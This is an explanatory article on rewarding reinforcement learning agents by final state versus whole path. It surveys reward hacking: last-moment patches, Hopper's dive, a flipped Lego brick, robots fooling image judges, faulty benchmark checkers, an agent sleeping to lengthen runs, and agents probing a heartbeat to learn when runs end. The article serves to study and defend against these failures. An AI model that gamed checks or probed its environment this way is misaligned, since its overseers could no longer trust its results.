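# Scoring Reinforcement Learning Agents on Final States or on Whole Trajectories

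## What does it mean to score a final state, a path or an average?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens. Over many attempts, training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The method has long been used in board games and robotics. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, describes its more recent use in large language models, first to fit their responses to human preferences, then to get mathematics and code right, and since 2024 to carry out long tasks that involve browsing the web or writing and debugging software.

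The designer of a training run can reward an agent based only on the state at the end of the run, or based on what happened along the way, for instance by averaging some measure over time. If only the final state counts, the agent may learn an action near the end that raises the measured score without lasting benefit. This last-moment trick is one kind of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Whether scoring the whole run deters such tricks or only moves them elsewhere depends on details that the phrase "scoring the whole run" tends to leave out.

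### Agents, episodes and returns

The standard model divides time into steps. At step t the agent observes the state of the environment, s_t, and takes an action, a_t. The environment then moves to a new state, which depends partly on the action and partly on chance, and the agent receives a reward. In chess the state is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the usual reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. In principle the state includes everything about the past that still affects the future. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose actions. For each state, the policy gives either an action or a probability for each possible action.

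One run of the agent, from a starting state to an end, is an episode, and T is its number of steps. The sequence of states and actions in an episode is its trajectory, or path. The sum of its rewards is the return. Often the sum gives later rewards less weight, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + … + γ^(T−1) r_T

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. Discounting keeps the sum finite when an episode might go on for ever. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that γ = 1 can be used when the episode length is fixed, though practitioners often keep it lower to prioritise short-term rewards. They also point out that with a fixed limit of T steps, the agent's objective covers only what happens within that limit. Whatever happens at step T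 + 1 adds nothing to the agent's score unless somebody arranges to measure it.

### Three separate choices

Let the state score g(s) be a number for how good the state s looks to whoever measures it. The measurement can miss things, so the score may differ from how good the state actually is. Given this score, the designer still has three decisions to make.

The first is what to score. A final-state reward depends only on the state in which the episode ends, g(s_T). A path-based reward depends on states or actions before the end as well. The time-averaged reward is a path-based reward of a simple kind, the mean of the state score over all steps:

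(1/T) × [g(s_1) + g(s_2) + … + g(s_T)]

There are many other ways to score an episode. A designer could take the worst score in the episode, or subtract a penalty whenever the agent does something forbidden, even if the episode ends well.

The second decision is how often the agent receives feedback. It may get a number after every step or a single number after the episode (once-per-episode feedback). The third is when to take the measurement: at step T, at a random step, or some time after the agent has stopped.

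What a reward scores doesn't determine when it arrives. People often confuse the two because final-state rewards usually arrive once, at the end, and path-based rewards often arrive step by step. Suppose a website is up for 60 steps out of 100, and the state score is 1 when it is up and 0 when it is down. The time average is 0.6. The designer can give the agent 0.01 after every step on which the site is up, or a single reward of 0.6 after the last step. With γ = 1 the return is the same, so the agent has the same objective either way, but the single reward gives it much less to learn from. With γ below 1 the returns differ, because discounting depends on when each reward arrives.

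Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study this arrangement, a path-based reward with feedback once per episode. Every state and action in their model carries its own reward, as usual, but the agent never sees the individual rewards. After each episode it learns which states it visited, which actions it took, and the sum of the rewards. They are motivated by cases such as self-driving cars, where a person can plausibly score a whole drive but will probably refuse to score every turn of the wheel. This feedback is less informative than step-by-step rewards, which generally can't be recovered from their sum.

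The reverse combination also exists: a reward at every step that adds up to a final-state score. Pay the agent, at each step, the change in the state score since the step before:

r_t = g(s_t) − g(s_(t−1))

Over an episode with γ = 1, these rewards sum to g(s_T) − g(s_0), the final score minus the starting score, because the intermediate scores cancel. The agent cannot influence the starting score, so these rewards favour the same policies as a single reward of g(s_T) at the end. If the website comes up at step 50 and goes down again at step 55, the agent gains 1 and then loses 1, so the five steps with the website up add nothing to the total.

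*Look Back to Reason Forward* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of this form. Its agent reads a very long document in chunks and keeps a running memory of limited size. After each chunk, the agent's reward is the change in how much of the correct answer its memory contains. Because the memory starts empty, these rewards add up to how much of the correct answer the final memory contains. Shi and colleagues do not train on this sum directly. They compare each step's reward with the rewards that other runs earned at the same step, and combine the result with other signals. Still, the example shows that rewarding an agent at every step does not necessarily make the path count.

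Tests that score a final state also differ in how long they observe it. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) give a language-model agent up to an hour to repair a broken server application. They then shut the agent down and watch the application for another 180 seconds under fresh traffic, recording how many requests succeed, how long they take and how many fail. They also restart the affected service or trigger the fault again to see whether the repair holds. They contrast this with simpler end checks in earlier tests. In AIOpsLab, a repair passes if every service is up afterwards, and in ITBench, it passes if the alert has cleared. All three tests score the state after the agent has finished its work, but *Incident-Arena* observes it for longer.

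Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, score the path instead. Their agent looks after a live application while about sixty faults arrive over an hour, with a further half hour for observation. One of their measures is the total harm to users over the run:

D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} q(t) dt

Here e(t) is the fraction of requests that fail at time t, ℓ(t) is the fraction that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and q(t) is the number of requests per unit of time. The integral adds up bad service over the whole run and gives busy moments more weight. Tian and colleagues divide it by its value for a run with the same faults and no intervention. They calculate the result afterwards from a sealed recording, so a score can measure the whole path without being given to the agent during the run. Both projects are tests, not training schemes, but a test score involves the same three decisions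 as a reward, and Tian and colleagues suggest that their measures could also be used for training.

If the designer picks one step uniformly at random, independently of what the agent does, and scores the state at that step, the expected score equals the time average. Measuring the state once at an unknown time is therefore a noisy way of scoring the path.

### Two senses of "trajectory-level reward"

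In papers on language-model agents, a "trajectory-level" reward very often depends only on the agent's final answer. The term can be confusing because researchers use "trajectory" to mean the whole record of what the agent does, including the text it writes, its calls to tools such as a search engine, the results it reads, and the final answer.

In *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026), for example, the agent makes several attempts at the same question. An attempt earns 1 if its final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. Its "trajectory-level outcome advantage" is that reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). If one attempt in four is right, that attempt gets about 1.5 and the others about −0.5 each. The number applies to everything the model wrote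 in that attempt, but it is calculated without any information about the searches. Shi and colleagues also calculate their "trajectory-level outcome reward" from the terminal state alone. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same kind of reward, giving the complete trajectory a 0 or 1 that depends on the question and the final answer. In all these cases, "trajectory-level" means that the whole run receives a single number. By the definitions above, these are final-state rewards with once-per-episode feedback.

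In the other sense, the reward depends on what the agent does during the run. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an agent that answers questions by searching through web pages and images. Their "trajectory reward" starts with a score between 0 and 1 for the final answer. It loses 0.1 for each of several bad habits, such as repeating a search, and gains 0.1 if the agent reached a fully correct answer without a forced instruction to use a tool. If the agent makes more than one tool call in any round, the whole reward is zero. Three runs that end with the same correct answer can therefore earn 1.1, 1.0 and 0.

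The term "outcome reward" is not much clearer. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agents, reserves it for signals based solely on whether the final answer is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, applies it to any model that gives one score to a complete response, whether the score represents correctness, human preference or some other notion of quality. A judge who reads the complete response may well be influenced by its reasoning. *InftyThink+* (2026) uses a "trajectory level" reward that depends solely on the final outcome unless an optional efficiency factor is switched on. That factor rewards brevity, which is a property of the run rather than the answer, so the reward is then arguably path-based.

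A quick way to sort these cases is by whether two runs that end in the same state could earn different rewards. They could not under the standard answer-matching reward, which *Search-P1* (2026) criticizes for ignoring the quality of the reasoning path.

### Where the state ends and the path begins

What counts as "the same place," though, depends on what the state includes. If it includes a log of everything that has happened so far, an inspector who arrives after the last step can judge the whole episode by reading the log. Formally, let h_t be the full history (s_0, a_0, s_1, …, s_t) and treat h_t as the state. Every path-based reward is then a function of the final state h_T. For a time average, a running total of the state score is enough in place of the full log.

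This construction has precedent. Yin and colleagues define the agent's state as the question plus the entire history of its reasoning, actions and observations, and Zhang also includes the conversation history in the state. Pardo and colleagues argue that in tasks with a time limit, the state should also include the number of steps remaining, because two otherwise identical situations differ if one has fifty steps left and the other has one.

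The log has to be tamper-proof, however, because an agent that can edit it could add a flattering entry just before the inspection. Tian and colleagues seal their recordings, and Fu and colleagues give the agent read-only access to the measurements and logs. In the system that Yin and colleagues train, when the history grows too long, the agent writes a summary that replaces it in the working context. This saves space and does no harm when the reward depends only on the final answer, but an inspector who had only that context would be reading the agent's own account of what it did.

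So the distinction between final-state and path-based rewards makes sense only if the state contains no reliable record of the past. In the website example, the state would be the current site without its history.

### A failing service

A small numerical example helps compare the scoring rules. An agent looks after an online service that has broken down. The episode lasts T = 100 steps, with no discounting. The state score is the health of the service, which is 1 at each step if the service works and 0 if it does not. It starts at 0 and stays there unless the agent acts.

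The agent can make a real repair, which lowers its reward by 0.3. This penalty may stand for computing time, effort or the risk of breaking something else. The repair takes effect after 40 steps, and the service is then healthy for the last 60. Or the agent can apply a temporary patch, such as restarting a process that will soon crash again. The patch lowers its reward by only 0.05 and works at once, but after 5 steps health falls back to 0. In the general notation for tricks, m is the rise in the state score, k is the number of steps the rise lasts and c is the reward the agent loses by using the trick, so the patch has m = 1, k = 5 and c = 0.05. The agent can choose when to apply the patch.

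| What the agent does | Cost | Steps with health 1 | Health at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | none | 0 |
| Real repair | 0.3 | 41 to 100 | 1 |
| Patch at step 50 | 0.05 | 50 to 54 | 0 |
| Patch at step 96 | 0.05 | 96 to 100 | 1 |

The second and fourth rows look the same at step 100, so an agent rewarded only for the final state does better with the easier patch, even though the repair has a higher average over time.

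## When is a last-moment trick the best policy?

Under a final-state reward, the agent maintaining the failing service earns the service's health at step 100, minus a penalty for its actions. The repair earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and a patch at step 96 earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Doing nothing earns 0, and a patch at step 50 earns 0 − 0.05 = −0.05. The best policy is therefore to leave the service broken for 95 steps and then patch it.

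In general a trick adds m to the final score and costs the agent c, so it pays whenever

m > c

The patch's duration k doesn't affect the reward as long as the effect survives until the check, so a patch that lasts 5 steps earns the same as one that lasts 50. The gain m is measured against what the final score would otherwise have been, so an agent that has already repaired the service gains nothing by patching it. The agent chooses the action with the larger net gain, which in this case is 0.95 for patching and 0.7 for repairing. It would do better to repair if the penalty for repairing were less than 0.05, or if the patch brought the service back to a health below 0.75.

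The final-state reward also gives the agent no reason to start a real repair early. A repair that starts at step 60 takes effect at step 100 and earns the same 0.7 as one that starts at step 1, though users get one healthy step instead of sixty. Discounting favors delay, because negative rewards count less when they come later. With γ = 0.99, the repair has a return of about 0.07 if it starts at step 1 and 0.20 if it starts at step 60, while the patch at step 96 has a return of 0.35.

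If the agent isn't penalized for effort, the patch and the repair both earn 1. The reward doesn't favor either one, so what the agent learns depends on which it finds more easily. Suppose an untrained agent picks at random among ten actions at every step, and one of the ten is the restart that patches the service. It will try the restart at least once during the last five steps in about 41 per cent of episodes. If the repair takes ten particular actions in a row, the chance that any given stretch of ten steps contains them is one in ten billion. Such an agent would almost certainly learn to patch. A language model that can already debug a server starts with a much better chance of finding the repair.

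### Four premises

The calculation rests on four premises:

1. The agent can raise the measured score without doing the task.
2. It knows, or can infer, when the episode ends.
3. The effect lasts until the check.
4. Nothing that happens after the check counts.

Whether an agent can raise the score without doing the task depends on what the score leaves out. The patched service really does work at step 100, so the health check is correct, but the score doesn't measure how long the service will keep working. Other measurements miss something about the run itself. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked language-model agents to work on a task for a set time, and recorded the length of each run with a timer that the agents could not alter. The length of a run is a stand-in for continued work, but an agent can lengthen a run just by waiting. In 14 of the 158 runs of OpenAI's GPT-6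 Astra that the paper reviewed and could classify, the agent explicitly slept after appearing to finish. The test attached no reward to running time, so it shows that agents can lengthen a run this way and sometimes do, but not how often training would produce the behaviour.

Agents often end the episode themselves, so they know which action will be their last. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko let the agent decide when to stop, up to a generous hidden limit. In *Realtime-Bench* (2026), which tests models on tasks that move in real time, an episode may end when the agent completes a web transaction or when a countdown runs out, and the scorer then evaluates the final state.

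Language models have had more trouble when a clock ends the episode. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents running GPT-5.1 negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. Agents told the time limit only at the start closed 4 per cent of deals. With a reminder of the seconds left at every turn, they closed 32 per cent. When the limit was a number of turns, they closed 98 per cent or more. The reminders may have helped partly by making the deadline more prominent, but in follow-up tests, repeating the original limit at every turn did not reliably have the same effect. The agents could evidently negotiate and plan around an end they could count towards.

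Newer models with access to a clock do better, though unevenly. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested agents on 222 tasks, with requested working times from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra ended 63 per cent of its runs within 5 per cent of the requested time, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in 4 per cent and typically missed by a factor of 2.9. They also asked the agents afterwards how long a run had taken, and Astra's typical error was 2.5 times as large when they removed the time cues from the record. A designer could therefore make the end harder to predict by withholding such cues.

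Designers often tell agents how much time they have, for good reasons. *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) describes software for running agents that displays the elapsed and remaining time at every turn, so that late in a run the model will protect a working result instead of exploring further. In *Timely Machine* (2026), the prompt states a time limit, and a run that exceeds it earns no reward. When the resulting model plays a text adventure game, its written reasoning mentions the seconds it has left. Agents may also look for this information unprompted. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation which reported that agents, believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs, had used an external "heartbeat" signal to probe when their runs would end.

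An agent acts on the end it expects, which may not be the real one. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at the AI company Cognition had seen Claude Sonnet 4.5 take shortcuts or leave tasks unfinished when it believed it was running out of space, even with plenty left. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks early in a similar way, but Claude Opus 4.5 did not. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested several models for this tendency on the Tower of Hanoi, a disc-moving puzzle, using only versions that fitted well within the models' limits. When a model's reasoning expressed worry about the limit, the model overestimated the length of its own output by about 24 per cent. Giving up because of this worry accounted for 73 per cent of Claude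 Sonnet 3.7's failures and 5 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. This is evidence that a mistaken belief about the end can change what an agent does, although giving up early is not a last-moment trick and usually lowers the score.

The patch's effect must last until the check, so the patch works only if the agent applies it during the last k steps. A longer-lasting patch has a larger k, which leaves the agent more room to misjudge when the end comes. An agent that can count to 100 needs only k = 1, but one that might act ten steps too early needs k to be at least 11. If the inspector keeps watching the service after the agent has stopped, as Fu and colleagues do, the patch must last through that period too.

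The remaining premise is that nothing after the check counts. This is true by default in most training because the environment resets between episodes. In the service example, this premise combines with the final-state reward to produce the last-moment trick, but ignoring what happens after the check can lead to such a trick even without a final-state reward.

### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues show this with a toy environment they call the Last Moment problem. It has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay, for a reward of 0, or jump to B, for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. The episode ends after T steps.

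We can find the best policy by working backwards from the end. With one step left, jumping earns 1 and staying earns 0, so the agent should jump. With two steps left, jumping earns 1 and then loses 1 in the trap, for a total of 0. Staying earns nothing now but lets the agent jump from A on the last step for a total of 1, so it should stay. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step.

| Steps left | Jump now | Stay, then do what is best | Best action |
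|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Jump |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Stay |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | Stay |
| n (2 or more) | 2 − n | 1 | Stay |

The best policy is to wait for T − 1 steps and then jump, which gives a return of 1. If the episode lasted even one step longer, the gain would be lost.

The reward here is path-based rather than a final-state reward, because the rewards at every step count. The trick works because the benefit of jumping comes at once, while the drawbacks would come only after the time limit. A simulated hopping robot that Pardo and colleagues trained dives forward at the end of its run for much the same reason. One remedy, bootstrapping, adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed the cut-off.

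An agent that can't tell how many steps remain cannot learn to wait until the last one and then jump, because it sees only "A" while it waits and has to follow the same rule at every step. During training it finds that jumping from A sometimes earns 1 and sometimes loses a great deal, and it can only average these results. Pardo and colleagues conclude that the best it can do is stay put. This is correct when T is 3 or more. With T = 2, an agent that flips a coin at each step does slightly better, earning 0.25 on average, because a jump at step 1 breaks even and a jump at step 2 earns 1.

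Adding the number of remaining steps to the state solves the problem. Pardo and colleagues call this time-awareness. If the episode length T never varies, the number of elapsed steps is enough, and the agent can count those itself.

Withholding time-awareness from an agent also removes its legitimate uses. In another of their environments, a small grid with two goals, each move carries a penalty of 1 and the agent has three steps to reach a goal. A time-aware agent stays where it is when both goals are too far away to reach in time. An agent without time-awareness heads for the nearest goal anyway and is penalised for moves that can't succeed. Their third example is a car stuck behind a queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50 per cent chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance, but also a 10 per cent risk of a collision, which ends the episode.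 The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

With one place to go and one step left, overtaking is better than waiting, with a success probability of 0.8 against 0.5. With two steps left, it is better to wait first and overtake only if the queue hasn't moved, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. So the best driver is careful while there is time and takes risks near the deadline, because the reward has no extra penalty for crashing over arriving late. This policy is reward hacking if the designer cares about crashes, and good time management if not.

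### How long is the last moment?

In the Last Moment problem, only the final step differs from the rest, however long the episode. The turnpike theorem generalises this. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) traces the name to economics, where Paul Samuelson and co-authors compared long-run growth to a journey near a fast toll road, or turnpike. Local roads may be best for a short trip. On a long trip, it is better to take the turnpike, even if that means a detour at each end, so most of the journey looks the same wherever it starts and finishes.

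*Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* proves a turnpike theorem for the kind of model that reinforcement learning uses, and Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, gives a short proof. The model has finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, a reward at each step, and a final reward that depends on the last state. For a task of T steps, there is a number K\*, which does not depend on T, such that every best action during the first T − K\* steps is also a best action in the same task without an end. If each state has only one best action in the endless task, the best policy over those steps is stationary, meaning that it depends on the state and not on the time. The approaching end or the final reward can change what the agent should do only in the last K\* steps.

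The proof starts with the endless task, where every wrong action is worse than the best one by at least a fixed amount Δ. If the task instead ends after k steps, the value of each state changes, but discounting shrinks that change by at least a factor of γ with each additional step. Once k is large enough that the change is below Δ/2 in every state, it is too small to make any wrong action optimal.

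When the service example is scored on its final state, the only rewards before the end are penalties for effort. An endless version of the task would never reach the final reward, so its best policy is to do nothing. The theorem then implies that, with discounting, the best policy for a long finite episode is to do nothing until the final phase. Even if the patch did not exist, an agent with γ = 0.99 would start the repair 40 steps before the end, at step 60 of 100 or step 9,960 of 10,000. Users would have more downtime in a longer episode but still only one healthy step.

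For continuous systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Trélat and Zuazua prove a more precise statement. At time t, the distance between the best path and the ideal steady state is at most a constant times

e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))

where ν is positive and, like the constant, does not depend on T. The deviation dies away exponentially after the start and grows again exponentially towards the end.

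A final phase that does not grow with T may still be long. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that K\* is finite for any fixed discount factor, but that in all but exceptional problems it goes to infinity as the discount factor approaches certain values. Without discounting, the theorem needs a further condition, roughly that one more step comes to be worth the same from every state. Piunovskiy gives an example of what can go wrong in a related problem, where a counter replaces the clock and the process ends when the counter falls below zero. One action earns a reward of 2 and lowers the counter by 2. The other earns slightly more but occasionally lowers the counter by 3, and on average it earns less per unit of the counter. The first action is better from even numbers, but the second is better from every odd number, however large, so the end affects the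 best action at any distance. This happens because an agent counting down in twos from an odd number wastes a unit at the end anyway, so an occasional drop of 3 loses less reward than the second action adds.

### When the horizon is too short

So far the cut-off has been the real end of the episode. Training methods sometimes introduce an earlier one by learning from short segments of long episodes, which makes learning more stable. In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) construct a case where this approach performs arbitrarily badly in offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes.

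At each of H + 1 steps, the agent chooses between a greedy action, which earns 1, and a patient action, which earns 0. A single greedy choice permanently sets a flag. After the last choice, an agent with the flag set falls into a trap and loses M, which is larger than H + 1. If a learner counts only the rewards up to the last choice, the best policy is to be greedy every time, for a return of H + 1. Over the whole episode, that policy earns H + 1 − M, which is negative, while always being patient earns 0. M can be arbitrarily large, so the loss has no upper limit. With ten choices and M = 1,000, for example, the greedy policy has a return of 10 up to the last choice and −990 over the whole episode.

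Here the shortened horizon makes the greedy action look best from the first step, so the damage extends beyond the last moment. This is compatible with the turnpike theorem, which holds the environment fixed while the episode gets longer. Nidadala and Guthi instead fix the horizon first, then choose an environment with the penalty just beyond it. A horizon a few steps longer would include that penalty, but for any horizon there is another environment in which the penalty comes later. Their result proves that this failure is possible, and how much it matters in practice depends on how long the harm from a real action takes to appear.

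## Which end-of-episode exploits have been documented?

Researchers have recorded several cases that look like last-moment tricks, but the problem differs between them. In some, the agent times an action to the end of the episode. In others, the final state passes the check although the agent has not done the task, and the same state would pass at any other time. In others still, the result is real when it is checked but does not last. Only some of these agents had learned from the reward they exploited. Much of the evidence comes from tests of already trained agents or from audits of the tests, so it shows what a check at the end can miss, but not whether training on such a check would produce the behaviour.

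### Actions timed to the end

The clearest example comes from Pardo and colleagues, who trained a simulated one-legged robot, called Hopper, in episodes of 300 steps. It earned reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright, and its input included the time remaining. It learned to hop efficiently for most of the episode and then throw itself forward at the end, in what they call a "photo finish". The dive adds some distance but leads to a fall. A fall would normally lose the robot reward by ending the episode early, but by then the episode is about to end anyway.

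In this case the agent did learn from the reward that the trick raises, and its behavior shows the timing clearly. However, the reward is path-based, as in the Last Moment problem. It makes little sense to ask about intent, because the policy is a neural network that turns readings from the robot's joints and a clock into movements, and training kept the movements that earned more reward.

It is also debatable whether the dive is an exploit, since diving is correct if the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps. Pardo and colleagues object to it only when the designer wants a robot that can keep going. To train such a robot, they still ended episodes at 200 steps but corrected for the cut-off by bootstrapping. The resulting agent hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Another agent, trained without discounting and unable to observe the remaining time, had a different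 fault. It stayed in one place and collected the bonus for being upright.

An agent playing the Atari game *Road Runner* also learned to time an action, but to the end of a level rather than the end of an episode. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that die near the end of level 1 so that they can replay part of it. According to the Farama Foundation's *Road Runner* page, the player starts with three lives and earns points by eating seeds, eating steel shot and destroying the coyote. Dying uses up a life but takes away no points, so an agent can raise its score by replaying a stretch of road it already knows how to run.

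The agents were trained on this score, which is a sum of points collected along the way, and the benefit of dying comes after the death. The exploit therefore depends on later rewards, unlike a last-moment trick, which works because the future doesn't count. This makes it more like the racing boat that circles for points than like Hopper's dive. It is also not the best possible policy. Saunders and colleagues note that the game gives players an incentive to stay alive, but their agents never became good enough to learn this. A better player would presumably earn more points by going on to level 2.

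Saunders and colleagues reduced these deaths but did not eliminate them. They defined any death on level 1 as a catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched the game and blocked every action that was about to kill the Road Runner. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over. The death rate fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Some deaths still occurred because the agent came across situations that the classifier misjudged.

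For comparison, Saunders and colleagues penalized other agents for dying instead of preventing their deaths. The penalty was 15,000 points larger than the best score the agents achieved, so no amount of replaying could make a death worthwhile. The death rate still did not appear to be heading for zero. In a similar comparison in Pong, they traced the continuing mistakes to forgetting. An agent that had stopped making a mistake gradually forgot how bad it was and had to repeat it to learn again. A death on level 1 therefore does not prove that an agent is using a replay strategy.

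### Passing the check without doing the task

Some well-known exploits have nothing to do with timing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. The agent turned the red brick upside down, which raised its bottom face by the height of the brick and was easier than lifting the brick and placing it accurately.

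The task comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, in which Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm with nine moving joints in episodes of 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. By default they gave a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, but they also designed intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Rewarding height is a natural choice for that purpose, since a brick on top of another is higher than one on the table.

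Ordinary trial and error on the faulty reward is enough to explain the result, because flipping the brick is easier than stacking it. Checking the brick at a different time would not have helped, because an upside-down brick is stable and would still pass an hour later. Averaging the height over the episode would have been slightly worse, because it would have rewarded the agent more for flipping the brick sooner. The remedy is to measure something else, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red brick's top face is above its bottom face and that its bottom face lines up with the top of the blue brick. They add that each such condition is easy to overlook.

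Agents can also fool judges who rely on images. In another case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, people rated an agent's attempts to grasp an object, and the agent learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding it. A more recent experiment replaced the human judge with a model that interprets images and text. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, starting from random actions and using only the model's running estimate of progress as the reward. Robots reached a success rate of 50 per cent on only 7 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, and on 5 with Google's Gemini. On many of the other tasks, the trained robot reliably received high progress estimates while its true success stayed near zero.

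Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 runs by hand, across all the judges they tested, and sorted the failures by their main cause. For GPT-5, 42 per cent of the failures came from the judge falsely detecting success, for instance because the gripper was near an object or hid it from view. For a judge they had trained specially for this purpose, the figure was 9 per cent, and robots trained with it succeeded on 24 tasks. These robots did learn from the reward they exploited, but they received it throughout the episode, so the cause was again what the judge measured rather than when it measured it.

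### An audit of robot benchmarks

These are individual cases, and people notice the striking ones. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often checks fail, and why. It audits 142 tasks in three sets of simulated robot tests: RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. Each task has an instruction, such as to shake a bottle, and a success checker, a short program that reads the simulation's state and returns success or failure. The episode ends at the first state the checker accepts. Developers usually confirm that a checker accepts an expert demonstration, but this doesn't show what it will return for a robot that stops halfway or does the task in another way.

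Their system, SimAudit, uses a language model to look for such states. The model reads the instruction and writes down what must be true for the task to be done, then reads the code and writes down what the checker accepts. It compares the two and proposes up to four states per task that the checker might judge wrongly. It then writes a program to produce each state in the simulator, with real robot motions where possible, and runs the original checker on it. Another model, which doesn't see the code, uses pictures of the scene to decide whether the checker's verdict is wrong.

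The models proposed 568 states, and the checker gave the predicted verdict on 183 of them. The reviewing model rejected about two thirds of these, often because the state required an object to move with nothing moving it. After Song and colleagues removed duplicates, 61 defects remained, in 49 of the 142 tasks. Two people checked all 61 and agreed that each was a defect. They also examined 50 of the rejected states and found no real defects. The audit took about 18 minutes and 78 US cents per task.

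In 40 of the 61 defects the checker reported a success that had not happened. In the other 21 it rejected a robot that had done what the instruction asked. Song and colleagues gave each defect one main cause:

| Main cause | Defects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A missing condition | 17 | The robot lifts a bottle but never shakes it, and passes |
| An indirect signal | 16 | The gripper has received the command to open but still holds a mouse in the air, and passes |
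| A requirement that is not in the instruction | 15 | The robot places a figure 8 after a half turn that makes no visible difference, and fails |
| A region that is too generous | 10 | A straw lies across the rim of a cup, and counts as inside it |
| A success that is only momentary | 3 | A stack of blocks passes while it is already toppling |

Only three defects are mainly about a success that doesn't last. In one, the robot stacks three blocks with an overhang that is small enough between each pair but too large for the whole stack. The checker accepts the stack, and the episode ends as a success. Within 60 milliseconds the stack is falling, and the same checker would reject it.

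Ten of the other defects, all in RoboTwin 2.0, also involve timing, because the checker reports success while the object is still in the gripper. In eight of them, the checker reads the command to open the gripper instead of the position of its fingers, which have not had time to move. Song and colleagues let all ten episodes continue, and each time the object dropped into the right place or stayed in the hand that was meant to receive it. A robot that would have finished the task gets credit slightly early, but a robot that would have stopped at that point gets the same credit. The recording ends too soon to distinguish them.

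Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers. They replaced indirect signals with physical measurements, added missing conditions, removed unstated ones, and required success to hold for one second. The repaired checkers still accepted 1,233 expert demonstrations, so the new rules had not made the tasks impossible. The last step was to score existing robot policies with both versions of each checker, on the same runs:

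| Benchmark | Tasks scored | Policies | Change in success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | All 50 | 5 | −2.7 to −3.9 |
| RoboCasa365 | 13 with a known defect | 6 | 0 to −3.8 |
| RoboDojo | 11 with a known defect | 6 | +0.9 to +9.1 |

The changes are modest, and the policies kept their ranking on all three benchmarks. On RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo the changes would be even smaller over the full set of tasks, because Song and colleagues scored only tasks in which they had found a defect. Scores on single tasks could change a great deal, however. In a bell-pressing task, the simulator can report contact across a gap of up to two centimetres, so the original checker passed robots that stopped in the air above the bell. Under the repaired checker, the success rate of the policy X-VLA fell from 95 per cent to 20 per cent and that of π0.5 fell to zero, while LingBot-VA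 kept all its successes.

Momentary success matters more in these runs than in the list of defects. Across the five policies on RoboTwin 2.0, the repairs changed 205 verdicts. Of these, 92 were presses without contact and 50, about a quarter, were successes that did not last a second. A typical example is a phone that tips over just after the robot puts it on a stand. Only one of the 31 defects in RoboTwin 2.0 has momentary success as its main cause, but the repaired checkers require success to last a full second on every task, so they also catch careless placements where the original conditions were sensible.

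None of this shows a policy learning to exploit a checker. The audit constructed its faulty states on purpose, and the policies were finished before Song and colleagues scored them, so they could not have learned from the audit. A phone that falls over was most likely placed clumsily. The results do show that robots reach such states without any special incentive, so a learning agent rewarded by the original checkers would probably reach them too. A training experiment would be needed to test whether it would then learn to seek them out.

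### When one good moment is enough

The original checkers in this audit accept the first successful state and end the episode there. Other evaluations let the robot continue but still count the earlier success. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a terminal to control simulated robots. Its evaluator tests for success at every simulation step and counts the episode as a success if any step passes, even if the robot later knocks the object over. Under this rule, the system with Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 99.0 per cent of episodes on one benchmark.

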